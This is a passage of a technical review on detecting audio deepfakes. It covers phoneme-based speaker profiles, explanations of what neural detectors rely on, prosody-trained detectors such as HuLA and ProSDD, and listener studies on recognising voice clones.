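Using vowels alone gave an EER of 29.5% on In-the-Wild, nearly as good as using all phonemes together. The EER was 31.6% for stops, 34.2% for fricatives, and 41.5% for the rare sounds "ch" and "j". Salvi and colleagues point out that frequent sounds produce more reliable profiles, so the ranking doesn't show that vowels are the hardest sounds to synthesize. In the controlled comparisons of consonants, fricatives were among the easiest sounds to classify.

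The method also shows which sounds differ from the profile. The researchers cloned the voices of Donald Trump and Queen Elizabeth II with ElevenLabs and had each clone repeat a sentence from a real recording of that person. The vowels that deviated most were "ee" and "ah" in Trump's clone and the weak vowel at the start of "about" in the Queen's. A court could examine such evidence more easily than a single score, but one sentence per person is too little to establish how often genuine speech deviates as much.

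### What phoneme profiles add

*Profiling the Voice* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. Instead of storing every example, the system fits a Gaussian mixture with up to five bell curves to each of a person's phonemes. It gives more weight to phonemes that the person pronounces consistently, and relies mainly on the 12 most consistent ones. If none of these occur in a short recording, it uses other phonemes, or broad groups such as vowels and fricatives. A separate model describes the voice as a whole, and the final score combines the two:

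score = 0.8 × phoneme score + 0.2 × whole-voice score

The researchers tested the system on an English collection called *Famous Figures* and on a new Chinese one with ten public figures. For the Chinese collection, they cloned each voice with five recent TTS systems, using the same texts as the real speech. They processed all the files identically. They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed.

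| Version | EER, Chinese | EER, English |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no reference | 21.1% | 14.0% |
| Reference, but no phoneme profiles | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Phoneme profiles, but no whole-voice model | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Full system | 11.4% | 7.2% |

Comparing a recording with the known speaker, even without phoneme profiles, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement over the original detector. Phoneme profiles accounted for the rest, lowering the EER by another 3.6 percentage points in Chinese and 2.4 in English.

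Nine published detectors did much worse on the same recordings, with EERs of 40% to 69%. But the original detector already far outperformed them before the researchers added any profile. The researchers build the profiles from genuine speech alone, but the features come from a network whose training included deepfakes. The results therefore don't establish how well the profiles would work without that training.

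### Finding suitable reference speech

This comparison requires little genuine speech. Genuine In-the-Wild clips average 3.7 seconds, so 100 clips contain about six minutes of speech. *Profiling the Voice* used 1% of each person's genuine clips. In the Chinese collection, this averages about 34 clips and four minutes per person, but ranges from roughly 20 seconds to 14 minutes. For comparison, Malinka and colleagues used about three minutes of speech to make each clone.

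The conditions of the reference recordings may matter more than their length. Both studies of phoneme profiles took reference clips and genuine test clips from the same collection. If some of these clips came from the same interview, they shared a microphone, a room and a speaking style, which would make genuine speech look closer to the profile. Salvi and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to this, because one close example is enough to produce a low distance. Taking the genuine test clips from interviews left entirely out of the profile would give a more realistic error rate.

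Scores may also need adjusting for the recording, because a distance that is normal in a noisy phone call could be suspicious in a studio interview. *Calibrating POI-based Synthetic Speech Detection* (Le Roux, Cuccovillo and Aichroth, 2025) presents a detector for a known speaker that adjusts its scores using statistics from the recording itself.

A neural detector given a reference recording may not compare it with the suspect one. *RAT* (2026) trained a detector with genuine recordings of the speaker as an extra input. The detector became more accurate, but it stayed more accurate even after the reference was removed. The extra recordings had improved the training without making the detector depend on them. Researchers can test whether a detector uses the reference by replacing it with another person's recording and seeing whether the score changes.

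Police laboratories do not yet have a validated procedure. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* (Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project by London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York to develop one. The researchers are examining vowels, consonants, long-term pitch, voice quality, hesitations and breathing, and plan to test the useful features on new recordings. For a related study, Wormald and colleagues have recorded 16 speakers across four accents. They plan to convert each voice into every other and clone each one with TTS, which could show whether a feature exposes both kinds of fake.

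### Vowel quality and prosody

The results for the vowel in "book" are not evidence about prosody, because formants determine the vowel, not the melody of a sentence. Long-term pitch, the prosodic measurement in the six-speaker study, was of little use.

This doesn't rule out smaller pitch cues. Yang and colleagues compared formants within particular vowels with pitch pooled over all vowels, so both the property and the level of detail differed. Pitch might also work better if researchers measured it separately after "s", "z" and "n". Twenty minutes of genuine speech would contain about 160 rare words for estimating a known speaker's usual pattern, but a ten-second suspect recording would still contain only one or two.

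## Whether neural detectors use phonetic cues and gain from them

Neural detectors learn which cues to use from recordings labelled real or fake, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones a detector picked up. Several detectors respond to speech sounds, especially noisy consonants, but they also respond to silence, and detectors with similar error rates can rely on different cues. In two studies, training a network both to detect fakes and to predict pitch lowered error rates on emotional speech, but neither study establishes that the network then used pitch to recognise the fakes.

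### From audio to a single score

Most current detectors start with a self-supervised speech model such as WavLM or XLS-R, which learns from unlabelled speech by predicting short hidden stretches from the rest. The model converts audio into one frame for every 20 ms, so a four-second clip becomes 200 frames. It represents each frame as a list of several hundred numbers or more.

In most of the model's many layers, each frame can take in information from every other frame, so the numbers for a frame in the middle of an "s" also reflect the neighbouring vowels, the speaker and the background noise.

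A classifier then combines the frames to score the whole clip. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) left WavLM unchanged and added a simple classifier. Its single convolutional block describes each point in time with 512 numbers. The classifier averages these over the clip and uses the averages to calculate one score for "real" and one for "fake". After training on ASVspoof 5, it had an EER of 8.5% on that dataset's 680,774 test clips. Other detectors also adjust the speech model during training, or give some frames more weight than others.

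Averaging over frames reduces the effect of brief events. A 40 ms jump in pitch after an "s" fills two of the 200 frames, so it can affect the score only if the network responds strongly to it or spreads the information to other frames.

### Linking a score to speech sounds

Taylor and colleagues wanted to know which speech sounds their detector's scores depend on. They used Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition that estimates how much each moment contributes to a score:

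importance at time t = Σ g(k) × a(k, t)

Here a(k, t) is the k-th of the 512 numbers at time t, and g(k) is how much the score changes per small change in that number. Suppose there are only two numbers, and their g values for the "fake" score are 2 and −1. A moment in an "s" with values of 0.9 and 0.1 has an importance of 1.7, while a moment in an "ah" with values of 0.3 and 0.5 has an importance of 0.1.

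The researchers calculated one such curve for the "fake" score and another for the "real" score. They then transcribed each clip with speech recognition software, marked the start and end of every phoneme with an automatic aligner, and averaged the importance over each phoneme. They corrected for how often each sound occurs in English.

They ranked the sounds by how much each sound's importance for the "fake" score varied between the 16 attacks in the test set, most of which are different synthesis systems. Differences between attacks explained 13.5% of the variation in importance for the vowel in "go", 11.5% for the vowel in "bed", 10.1% for "s" and 9.8% for "f". These are medium effects by the usual convention. A high-ranked sound matters more for some generators than for others, but it isn't necessarily among the most important sounds overall.

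The most informative sounds also differed between speakers. For one speaker they included "l", "b" and the vowel in "father", and for another they included "sh" and the vowels in "go" and "bird". This detector apparently doesn't rely on the same few sounds to identify every fake.

The evidence for "real" tended to peak near the boundary between two sounds, at a median distance of 10 to 15 ms, while the evidence for "fake" peaked further inside a sound, 37 to 56 ms from the nearest boundary. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the detector uses transitions to recognise human speech and steady stretches to recognise synthetic speech. The effect of a consonant on pitch begins at such a boundary, but so do formant movements and the noise burst of a "t". The study did not measure pitch. The distances for "real" are shorter than one 20 ms frame, so small alignment errors could matter.

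Pauses and other non-speech accounted for 7% to 25% of the total importance, depending on the attack. For a unit-selection attack, they provided about a quarter of the evidence for "real", compared with only 7% for a neural TTS system. Yet the detector recognised the two attacks about equally well, with EERs of 5.5% and 6.5% respectively.

### Why importance is not a cause

A peak over an "s" does not show that the consonant is the problem, because the frame also contains information from elsewhere in the clip, and the "s" may be where background noise is easiest to detect. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish causes and plan to test what happens when they remove particular phonemes.

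For *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, researchers trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5, all using WavLM but each with a different classifier (AASIST, CA-MHFA or SLS). They calculated which frames in 100 clips influenced the score most. Three of the researchers then listened to the clips and described what they heard in those frames.

AASIST seemed to rely mostly on silence and background noise; CA-MHFA on short stretches within speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants; and SLS on word boundaries and gaps in the spectrum. The researchers then altered these properties in the whole test set. The table shows the EERs.

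| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Silent frames replaced by mostly average real silence | 5.1% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Loudest speech frames replaced by their neighbours | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Frequencies from 1,000 to 1,600 Hz weakened | 4.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The results only partly match the descriptions. Replacing the silence shifted AASIST's scores so far that it accepted 99.99% of fakes at its old threshold. But its EER rose by only one percentage point, so with a new threshold it could still separate real from fake almost as well. Most of the information that separates the two classes must therefore come from something other than silence.

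Removing the loudest speech frames, which are probably mostly vowels, hurt AASIST far more than CA-MHFA, the detector that supposedly concentrates on phonemes. With the threshold unchanged, the share of fakes AASIST accepted rose from 4% to 22%, while the share of real recordings it rejected rose only from 4% to 9%. The researchers suggest that AASIST treated the edits as signs of synthesis, but that should mainly have made it reject more real recordings. AASIST may depend on loud speech more than the listening test suggested. CA-MHFA could have relied on quieter consonants, which this edit did not remove.

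Combining the scores of all three detectors lowered the EER only slightly, from 4.0% for the best single detector to 3.8%. If the detectors used largely independent evidence, the gain should have been bigger. The researchers attribute the small gain to shared weaknesses, mainly compression.

What a detector relies on also depends on the dataset. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) reports that non-speech was the most important part of a recording overall, but loud speech was most important on In-the-Wild. Among the speech sounds in fakes from ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels were most important, followed by consonants. The study warns that an explanation of a single clip may not hold for the whole dataset.

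Researchers could test whether a detector uses a particular phonetic cue by changing only that cue. For example, they could flatten the pitch rise after each "s" in real recordings and check whether the detector's "fake" score goes up. Changing the pitch leaves other traces in the audio, so they would also need control versions processed with the same software but with the pitch unchanged.

### Voiced and unvoiced speech

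Another approach is to train separate detectors on different types of speech sound. In *Investigating voiced and unvoiced regions of speech for audio deepfake detection*, Sivaraman, Tak and Khoury (2025) split recordings into voiced parts, where the sound repeats regularly because the vocal folds vibrate, and unvoiced parts, where it does not. They trained an AASIST detector on each and compared the two with detectors trained on the full audio and on speech without pauses. These detectors work directly on the waveform, without a self-supervised model.

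The recordings came from MLAAD, a multilingual dataset with 52 synthesis systems, and the test set contained only systems absent from the training data. The unvoiced parts were more informative than the voiced ones. Combining the scores of the voiced and unvoiced detectors gave a lower EER than a detector trained on the full audio.

This result is better evidence than an importance curve, because a detector can't use audio it never receives. It also counts against pitch as the main cue, because unvoiced speech has no f0 but was more useful for detection than voiced speech, which contains all the pitch, jitter and shimmer.

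Sun and colleagues infer from the study that current systems fail to reproduce unvoiced sounds, particularly fricatives and stops. This agrees with the controlled comparisons, in which fricatives were among the easiest consonants to classify. But room and microphone sound is also easier to detect in a quiet "f" than under a loud vowel. All the real recordings come from one audiobook collection, M-AILABS, so the detector for unvoiced speech could partly have learned how that collection was recorded. In the controlled comparisons, fricative classifiers trained on one corpus did worse than guessing on another. Repeating the voiced and unvoiced comparison with real speech from a new source would show whether the detector for unvoiced speech also fails on a new corpus.

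### Detectors built around phonemes

Some researchers build phonemes into the detector instead of looking for them afterwards. Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, start from the idea that a detector should judge each type of sound separately and then combine the results:

P(fake) = Σ w(i) × P(fake if the sound is i)

Here w(i) is the probability that sound i is present. If a frame has a 70% chance of being "ah", a 20% chance of being "p" and a 10% chance of being a pause, and the three judgements are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.59.

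Their detector uses XLS-R for the audio and a second network that recognises 61 types of sound. For each type, it learns a list of numbers called a query. It compares each query with all the XLS-R frames to compute a weighted average of the frames. It then combines the 61 averages using weights it learns during training, and researchers can read off these weights for every clip.

The phoneme design did not improve detection on the two large datasets. The table compares it with a similar detector that uses XLS-R alone. Both detectors use learned weights.

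| Dataset | XLS-R alone | With phoneme queries |
|---|---|---|
| LJ Speech and one TTS system | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8.8% | 9.8% |

The improvement on LJ Speech is uncertain because the test set has only 98 clips. The 95% confidence intervals run from 11% to 30% for XLS-R alone and from 7% to 22% for the phoneme version.

Chhibber and colleagues proposed the design mainly to explain a detector's decisions. On ASVspoof 2019, it gave high weights to pauses, affricates ("ch" and "j"), fricatives and stops, and low weights to vowels. They then trained separate detectors, each using the queries for only one group of sounds. The EER was 6.6% with stops, about 7% with affricates, nasals, fricatives or pauses, 7.5% with sounds like "l" and "w", and 8.2% with vowels. They conclude that stops alone contain enough information to match the full detector.

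However, the "stops" detector can also use sounds other than stops. The design averages the phoneme recogniser's output over the whole clip before forming the queries, so no query contains information about where its sound occurs, and each can draw on any frame, including vowels and pauses. This would explain why a detector limited to the queries for "ch" and "j" had an EER of about 7%, even though many short clips contain neither sound.

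It would also explain the scores of two clips that Chhibber and colleagues analyse in detail. Every group of sounds scored above 0.95 in the fake clip and 0.0000 in the real one. A generator that struggles with stops but produces good vowels should have led to more varied scores. To test the groups properly, researchers would have to remove the frames of all other sounds before the queries use them, or restrict each query to the frames of its own sound.

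### Inconsistencies across a sequence of sounds

A generator could also produce each sound well but combine the sounds in ways no speaker would. *Phoneme-Level Feature Discrepancies* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a detector for such inconsistencies.

The detector first assigns a phoneme to each WavLM frame. It then averages neighbouring frames that have the same phoneme, so "hello" becomes five lists of numbers, two of them for the gliding final vowel, however slowly someone says it. A graph attention network then links each phoneme to up to ten of those that follow and calculates how strongly each phoneme should influence the ones it is linked to.

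The training also uses altered copies of the training clips, in which each phoneme has a 20% chance of being replaced by the same phoneme from another clip. All of these copies are labeled fake, even if the original was real, so the detector has to learn to judge whether the sounds in a clip belong together.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four datasets. On the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, it had an EER of 7.1%, compared with 14.8% for the best of ten other detectors. After training on the English, German and Spanish parts of MLAAD, it had an EER of 5.4% on five other languages from that dataset and 16.1% on In-the-Wild, where the best competing detector had 21.7%.

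They also removed parts of the detector and measured the EER on In-the-Wild again:

| Version | EER |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 16.1% |
| Without the swapped phonemes | 22.3% |
| Without the training goal that keeps its features close to those used for phoneme recognition | 26.1% |
| Without the graph of neighbouring phonemes | 28.7% |
| Without phoneme averaging, swapping or the graph | 32.8% |

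The links between neighbouring sounds seem to help this design a lot, but its final error rate is well above the 3.4% that Combei and colleagues reached on In-the-Wild by averaging the features of a larger speech model, without using phonemes. This gap suggests that a good speech model makes an explicit sequence of phonemes unnecessary for this dataset. It does not measure the value of phonemes, because the detectors used different training data and Zhang and colleagues tested only three seconds of each clip.

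The phoneme recogniser also has an error rate of about 40% on its validation data. Its labels may therefore matter less than the division of speech into stretches with a steady sound. Averaging over random stretches of similar length would test this.

The detector is unlikely to be using the brief pitch rise after a voiceless consonant, because averaging over a whole vowel blurs a change that lasts 40 ms. Averaging also removes the explicit duration of each sound.

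### HuLA: learning pitch before learning fakes

The other line of research teaches the speech model about prosody during training. Mahapatra, Ulgen and Sisman (2025) argue that people recognise synthetic speech partly because they have heard so much natural prosody, and that a network might benefit from similar experience. They train their system, HuLA, in two stages.

1. The network, a version of XLS-R with 300 million parameters, receives about 100 hours of real speech from LibriSpeech. For every 20 ms frame, it has to predict f0 and whether the frame is voiced. A pitch tracker supplies the correct answers.
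2. The network then trains on real and fake speech from ASVspoof 2019. It has to tell them apart while continuing to predict f0 and voicing.

The researchers convert f0 to z-scores for each speaker. They set unvoiced frames to 0, which is also the value for a voiced frame at the speaker's average pitch. The separate voicing prediction distinguishes the two.

The quantity that the network minimises in the second stage is

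total error = classification error + 0.4 × (f0 error + 0.2 × voicing error)

HuLA uses only its classifier to classify a new recording. It doesn't compare the pitch it would predict with the pitch in the recording, so prosody can affect the result only through what the speech model learned.

The table compares HuLA with an XLS-R detector that uses the SLS classifier and is trained only to separate real speech from fake. The middle column shows HuLA without its first stage. The fake speech used to train all three came only from ASVspoof 2019.

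| Test set | XLS-R + SLS | HuLA, second stage only | Full HuLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (phone transmission) | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 25.4% | 23.1% | 17.3% |
| EmoFake (emotional voice conversion) | 8.8% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixed Emotions | 16.9% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| HABLA (Latin American Spanish) | 11.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| ADD 2022 (Mandarin) | 36.9% | 33.4% | 32.5% |

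Mahapatra and colleagues consider ASVspoof 5 a test of expressive speech because it includes modern generators. The largest improvements are on that dataset and on EmoFake. Mixed Emotions has only 160 real recordings, so the difference between 16.9% and 16.3% amounts to one recording. In Spanish, the full system did worse than the baseline, although the researchers describe it as better in both foreign languages. They suggest that first-stage training on English speech may have made the network less suited to Spanish.

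### ProSDD: choosing the right prosody for a hidden moment

The same group changed the prosody task in a later system, *ProSDD* (Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026). They hide stretches of eight frames, or 160 ms, and train XLS-R to identify what was there. The correct answer for each hidden frame combines a description of the speaker's voice with one of the pitch, voice activity and energy at that moment.

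The network has to pick this answer from 101 candidates. Fifty of the wrong ones combine the right speaker with the prosody of another moment in the same clip, and the other 50 combine the right prosody with another speaker. The error is

error = −ln(e^(s₀ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(s ÷ τ))

Here s is the similarity between the network's prediction and a candidate, s₀ is the similarity for the correct candidate, and the sum covers all 101 candidates. The constant τ is 0.07 in the first stage, small enough that a candidate whose similarity is only 0.3 higher than another's is about 73 times as probable.

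As in HuLA, the first stage uses about 100 hours of real speech from LibriSpeech, and the second combines the prosody task with detection. In the second stage, the network processes each clip twice, once with some frames hidden for the prosody task and once in full to decide whether the clip is real. The classifier averages the frames and applies two small layers.

The next table has EERs after training on ASVspoof 2019. EmoSpoof-TTS contains emotional speech from TTS systems.

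| Test set | XLS-R + SLS | ProSDD without prosody tasks | ProSDD, second stage only | Full ProSDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 3.0% | 25.2% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 25.4% | 28.1% | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| EmoFake | 8.8% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| EmoSpoof-TTS | 18.9% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 9.5% |

The full system halved the baseline's EER on EmoSpoof-TTS, but the prosody task contributed little to that improvement. The version without the task had an EER of 10.0%. Adding the task only in the second stage raised the EER to 15.0%, and adding the first stage brought it down to 9.5%.

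The version without prosody also performs unusually badly on ASVspoof 2019. Its EER there is 6.8%, about twelve times that of the SLS detector, which uses the same speech model and training data. Some other flaw in its classifier or training must be responsible, so comparing the full system with this version probably exaggerates the benefit of prosody.

The researchers also trained the systems on ASVspoof 5 and tested them on its test set. ProSDD had an EER of 7.4%, compared with 39.6% for XLS-R with SLS. This gap mainly reflects a poor baseline, because other detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 without a prosody task do about as well as ProSDD or better. Chhibber and colleagues' detector that averages XLS-R features had an EER of 8.4%, and SLS with WavLM had 4.0% in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*. On EmoFake, ProSDD's EER was 25.1% after this training.

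### Prosody or more real speech

The first stage in both systems adds a prosody task and a large amount of real speech at the same time. ASVspoof 2019 has only 2,580 real training clips, all from one collection of studio recordings. LibriSpeech adds 28,539 clips from many other speakers and rooms. A network trained on LibriSpeech might reject fewer unfamiliar real voices, whatever task it learned from those clips.

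The choice of recordings could also favour ASVspoof 5. LibriSpeech consists of volunteers' audiobook recordings from LibriVox, and according to Chhibber and colleagues, the real speech in ASVspoof 5 also comes from LibriVox. The first stage has no "real" and "fake" labels, so the network can't directly learn that audiobooks are real, but it may represent such recordings better afterwards. The shared source can't explain the improvement on EmoFake, whose real speech comes from a separate collection of emotional speech.

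The second stage gives better evidence that prosody helps, because it uses the same recordings with or without the additional task, so more real speech can't explain the gains. Adding the task at this stage reduced the EER on EmoFake from 8.8% to 5.2% in HuLA and from 14.0% to 6.4% in ProSDD. On ASVspoof 5, however, HuLA's improvement came mostly from the first stage, while ProSDD's came entirely from the second.

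Even if the prosody task does help, the detector may not be finding fakes by their prosody. When a network with 300 million parameters trains on 25,380 clips, it can lose much of what it had learned about speech in general and overfit to quirks of those clips. Training it to predict something about every frame could prevent this. If that is why the task helps, predicting phonemes might work just as well as predicting pitch.

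Three comparisons would separate these explanations:

- Train on the same LibriSpeech recordings with XLS-R's original task, which has no special connection to prosody.
- Keep the prosody task but give each recording the pitch track of another one. If this helps as much as the correct pitch, the network isn't benefiting from prosody.
- Flatten or exaggerate the pitch of real test recordings and check whether HuLA's scores react more than those of a detector that never learned to predict pitch.

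Each version would need several training runs, because the EER of a single design can vary widely between runs, as it did in Müller and colleagues' 2022 test. The HuLA and ProSDD tables give one value per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

On the present evidence, the prosody task probably helps against emotional voice conversion, and additional real speech may account for much of the rest.

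Neither system tests whether detectors can use the effects of single consonants on pitch. HuLA's f0 task penalizes the network only slightly for missing them. Suppose a four-second clip has 120 voiced frames and six vowels after voiceless obstruents, and the consonant raises pitch by half a standard deviation in the first two frames of each of these vowels. A network that missed these rises but predicted everything else perfectly would still account for about 97.5% of the variation in pitch. To help a detector learn the effect, researchers could give more weight to errors in the first 40 ms of each vowel.

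## What listeners and forensic examiners hear

HuLA, the detector that learns to predict pitch, is based on the idea that people recognise synthetic speech partly because they have heard so much natural prosody. That experience is no longer enough for them to detect fakes reliably. In a 2023 test, listeners detected 73% of the fakes. In two tests published in 2025, they could hardly tell commercial voice clones from human speakers. Listeners often say they relied on intonation, pauses and breathing, but they cite the same cues when they are wrong.

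### Judging whole clips

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 listeners. The real clips came from one English and one Mandarin reader, and the fakes were the same sentences generated with the text-to-speech model VITS. Listeners who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73.0% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real clips. Those who heard both versions of a sentence picked out the fake 85.6% of the time. Hearing five example fakes beforehand improved a confidence-weighted score by less than four percentage points, and listeners who replayed clips more did no better.

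Later tests cover more voices and newer generators:

- Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 Americans with ElevenLabs and had 300 people judge single clips.
- Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 human voices, an ElevenLabs clone of each, and 40 generic ElevenLabs voices that imitate nobody in particular. In their final experiment, 50 listeners judged all 120.
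- Srinivasa Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, tested commercial and open-source systems on 135 Americans. Their hardest test used conversational speech by professional actors.
- Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game with fakes from 138 systems.

The last column of the table averages the two accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

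| Study | Fakes | Real clips correct | Fakes correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | VITS | 68% | 73% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong | All 138 systems | 64% | 71% | 68% |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial systems | 64% | 61% | 63% |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic ElevenLabs voices | 72% | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 72% | 30% | 51% |
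| Srinivasa Varadhan and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 71% | 30% | 50% |
| Srinivasa Varadhan and colleagues | PlayHT clones | 71% | 29% | 50% |

Open-source systems were easier to recognise. The best one in the test with actors, F5-TTS, was judged human 50% of the time, compared with 71% for the actors.

The averages for ElevenLabs clones range from 50% to 64%, probably in part because the clips differed. Lavan and colleagues used single read sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every human and synthetic clip. Barrington and colleagues included unscripted speech and found that people judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and in a follow-up with 30 listeners they could not separate the effect of length from the effect of speaking without a script.

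### Whether people now distrust real speech

Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021, in which 472 players heard fakes from 13 older systems. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of real recordings.

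The 2026 players also found real and fake speech harder to tell apart, since greater suspicion alone should have made them catch more fakes. If impressions of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between their averages was 1.2 standard deviations in the 2021 results and only 0.9 in the 2026 results. With the 2021 gap, listeners who reject 36% of real clips should catch about 80% of fakes, but the 2026 players caught 71%.

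The quality of the fakes also affects how people judge real speech. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners called 81% of them human when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the others were voice clones. The lower accuracy on real speech in 2026 could be a reaction to better fakes within the game, rather than distrust people bring from daily life. The real clips had also changed, and now included In-the-Wild recordings, many of them noisier than studio speech.

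Players learned the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, although weaker players may have stopped earlier.

### Marking suspicious stretches

Listeners can judge a whole clip correctly without hearing the fake part. So in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to mark where a recording sounded artificial. Each person heard 20 clips of more than ten seconds, with quiet environmental noise added. Five were real, five were fully synthetic, and ten were real recordings with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. The researchers divided the clips into 0.2-second windows and counted how many the listeners marked.

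| Type of speech | Share of windows marked |
|---|---|
| Real clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Real parts of mixed clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of mixed clips | 29.3% |

In clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, people marked synthetic passages 2.6 times as often as real ones. The surrounding real speech probably helped, because it showed what the speaker should sound like. But listeners may have noticed the splices or a change of voice rather than a flaw in the synthetic speech. The study didn't record which cue prompted each mark.

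The 8.3% for fully synthetic clips understates how well listeners did. They could flag a single moment instead of a whole stretch, and one flag counted for only about 0.4 seconds. Someone who thought an entire clip was fake but flagged it once would have been scored as missing nearly all of it. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the marks, they classified a clip as fully synthetic only if the marks covered more than 70% of it. None of the five fully synthetic clips reached that level, but all five counted as partly synthetic, compared with at most one of the five real clips.

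Listeners also rated the fully synthetic clips 1.15 points lower than the real ones on a five-point quality scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen infer that people can sense a difference without using it to decide whether a clip is real. That is plausible, but their statistical model accounts for differences between listeners and not between clips, so a few bad-sounding clips among the five could have produced much of the gap in ratings.

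The listeners were overconfident. Their average confidence was 71.5%, but their pooled marks were correct for 12 of the 20 clips (60%). Warning them about a malicious actor, or labelling a clip as coming from a verified source, had no reliable overall effect on their accuracy.

### Recognising the same person

In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played 304 people pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips of one person, for 83% of pairs with a real clip and a clone of that person, and for 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

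The clones were therefore much more convincing than a similar-sounding stranger, but less convincing than real recordings. About 59% of the listeners accepted every pair of real clips from one person, while 27% accepted every pair with a clone. The listeners were judging strangers' voices, so these results don't show whether a clone would fool a relative or colleague.

### The cues people name

Barrington and colleagues asked listeners afterwards how they had decided. Those who judged whether single clips were real most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise. The most accurate fifth mentioned inflection most often, while the least accurate fifth mentioned inflection and breathing equally often. The most accurate listeners mentioned the pace of speech more often. Barrington and colleagues suggest that breathing may mislead people, while pace and accent may still help.

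In the test by Mai and colleagues, people mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether or not they judged the speech correctly. But this comparison was based on word counts, which can't distinguish a listener who found the pauses natural from one who found them odd.

Srinivasa Varadhan and colleagues had 15 listeners choose from a list of flaws whenever they thought a clip was synthetic. The table shows how often the listeners chose the most common flaws for one actor's voice.

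| Flaw | Human | Commercial systems | Open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital voice quality | 6.9% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Unnatural pauses | 4.0% | 6.7% | 22.8% |
| Flat or monotonous | 2.2% | 5.1% | 20.6% |
| Unnatural pitch | 5.8% | 5.6% | 17.2% |

All four cues were useful signs of an open-source system. For commercial systems, "unnatural pitch" was useless because listeners complained about the real actor's pitch just as often. Flat delivery was a slightly better sign, but listeners rarely noticed it.

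Background noise is a useful cue only with some recordings. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' two experiments mentioned it 79 times, but the average noise level had no significant effect on their accuracy. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), an October test of the voice-cloning system Qwen3-TTS, all three annotators named background and channel sounds as cues, such as the beeps around air-traffic radio messages. These cues worked because only the real recordings had such sounds, but a forger could easily add them. The annotators also said that clones kept a steadier speaking rate than people do, and two found the clones emotionally flatter.

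Judgements based on accent may partly reflect what a listener is used to. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, British listeners rated British-accented voices as more real than American-accented ones, and this effect did not differ consistently between human and AI voices. Müller and Choong cite earlier research in which preconceptions about accents and noise misled listeners.

### Audible and measurable differences

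Breathing is a weak cue for a listener with a five-second clip, but Layton and colleagues' software used it successfully by measuring breaths over many minutes. A person could in principle do the same, but few would track breaths for that long.

Other differences are easy to measure but hard to hear. Listeners in Krug and colleagues' experiment barely noticed the small pitch movements that consonants cause. Bhyravajjula and colleagues' classifiers distinguished single fricatives produced by recent cloning systems from human ones with an AUC of 0.95, while people who hear whole sentences from commercial voice clones sometimes do no better than chance. The comparison is uneven, because each classifier had learned from labelled examples of one speaker and one system. But it suggests that software might find differences in a recording even when listeners hear no flaws.

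### Labels from trained linguists

Trained listeners might describe flaws more consistently. In *Linguistically Augmented Audio Speech Data (LinguAS)* (Keaton, Khanjani and colleagues, 2026), three linguists labelled more than 800 English clips. For each clip, they noted whether they heard anything abnormal in five properties:

- pitch, including flat intonation and sudden jumps
- pauses that were too long, too short or in the wrong place
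- the short bursts of noise in consonants such as "p" and "t"
- breathing
- audio quality, such as a tinny, echoing or robotic sound.

The linguists worked independently and disagreed on only four clips, which is remarkably few for yes-or-no impressions of five properties. They then discussed those four until they agreed. But the team's linguists had chosen the properties together after listening to examples, so outside linguists might agree less. If the labellers knew which clips were fake, this would also have raised their agreement and made the labels seem more useful than they are.

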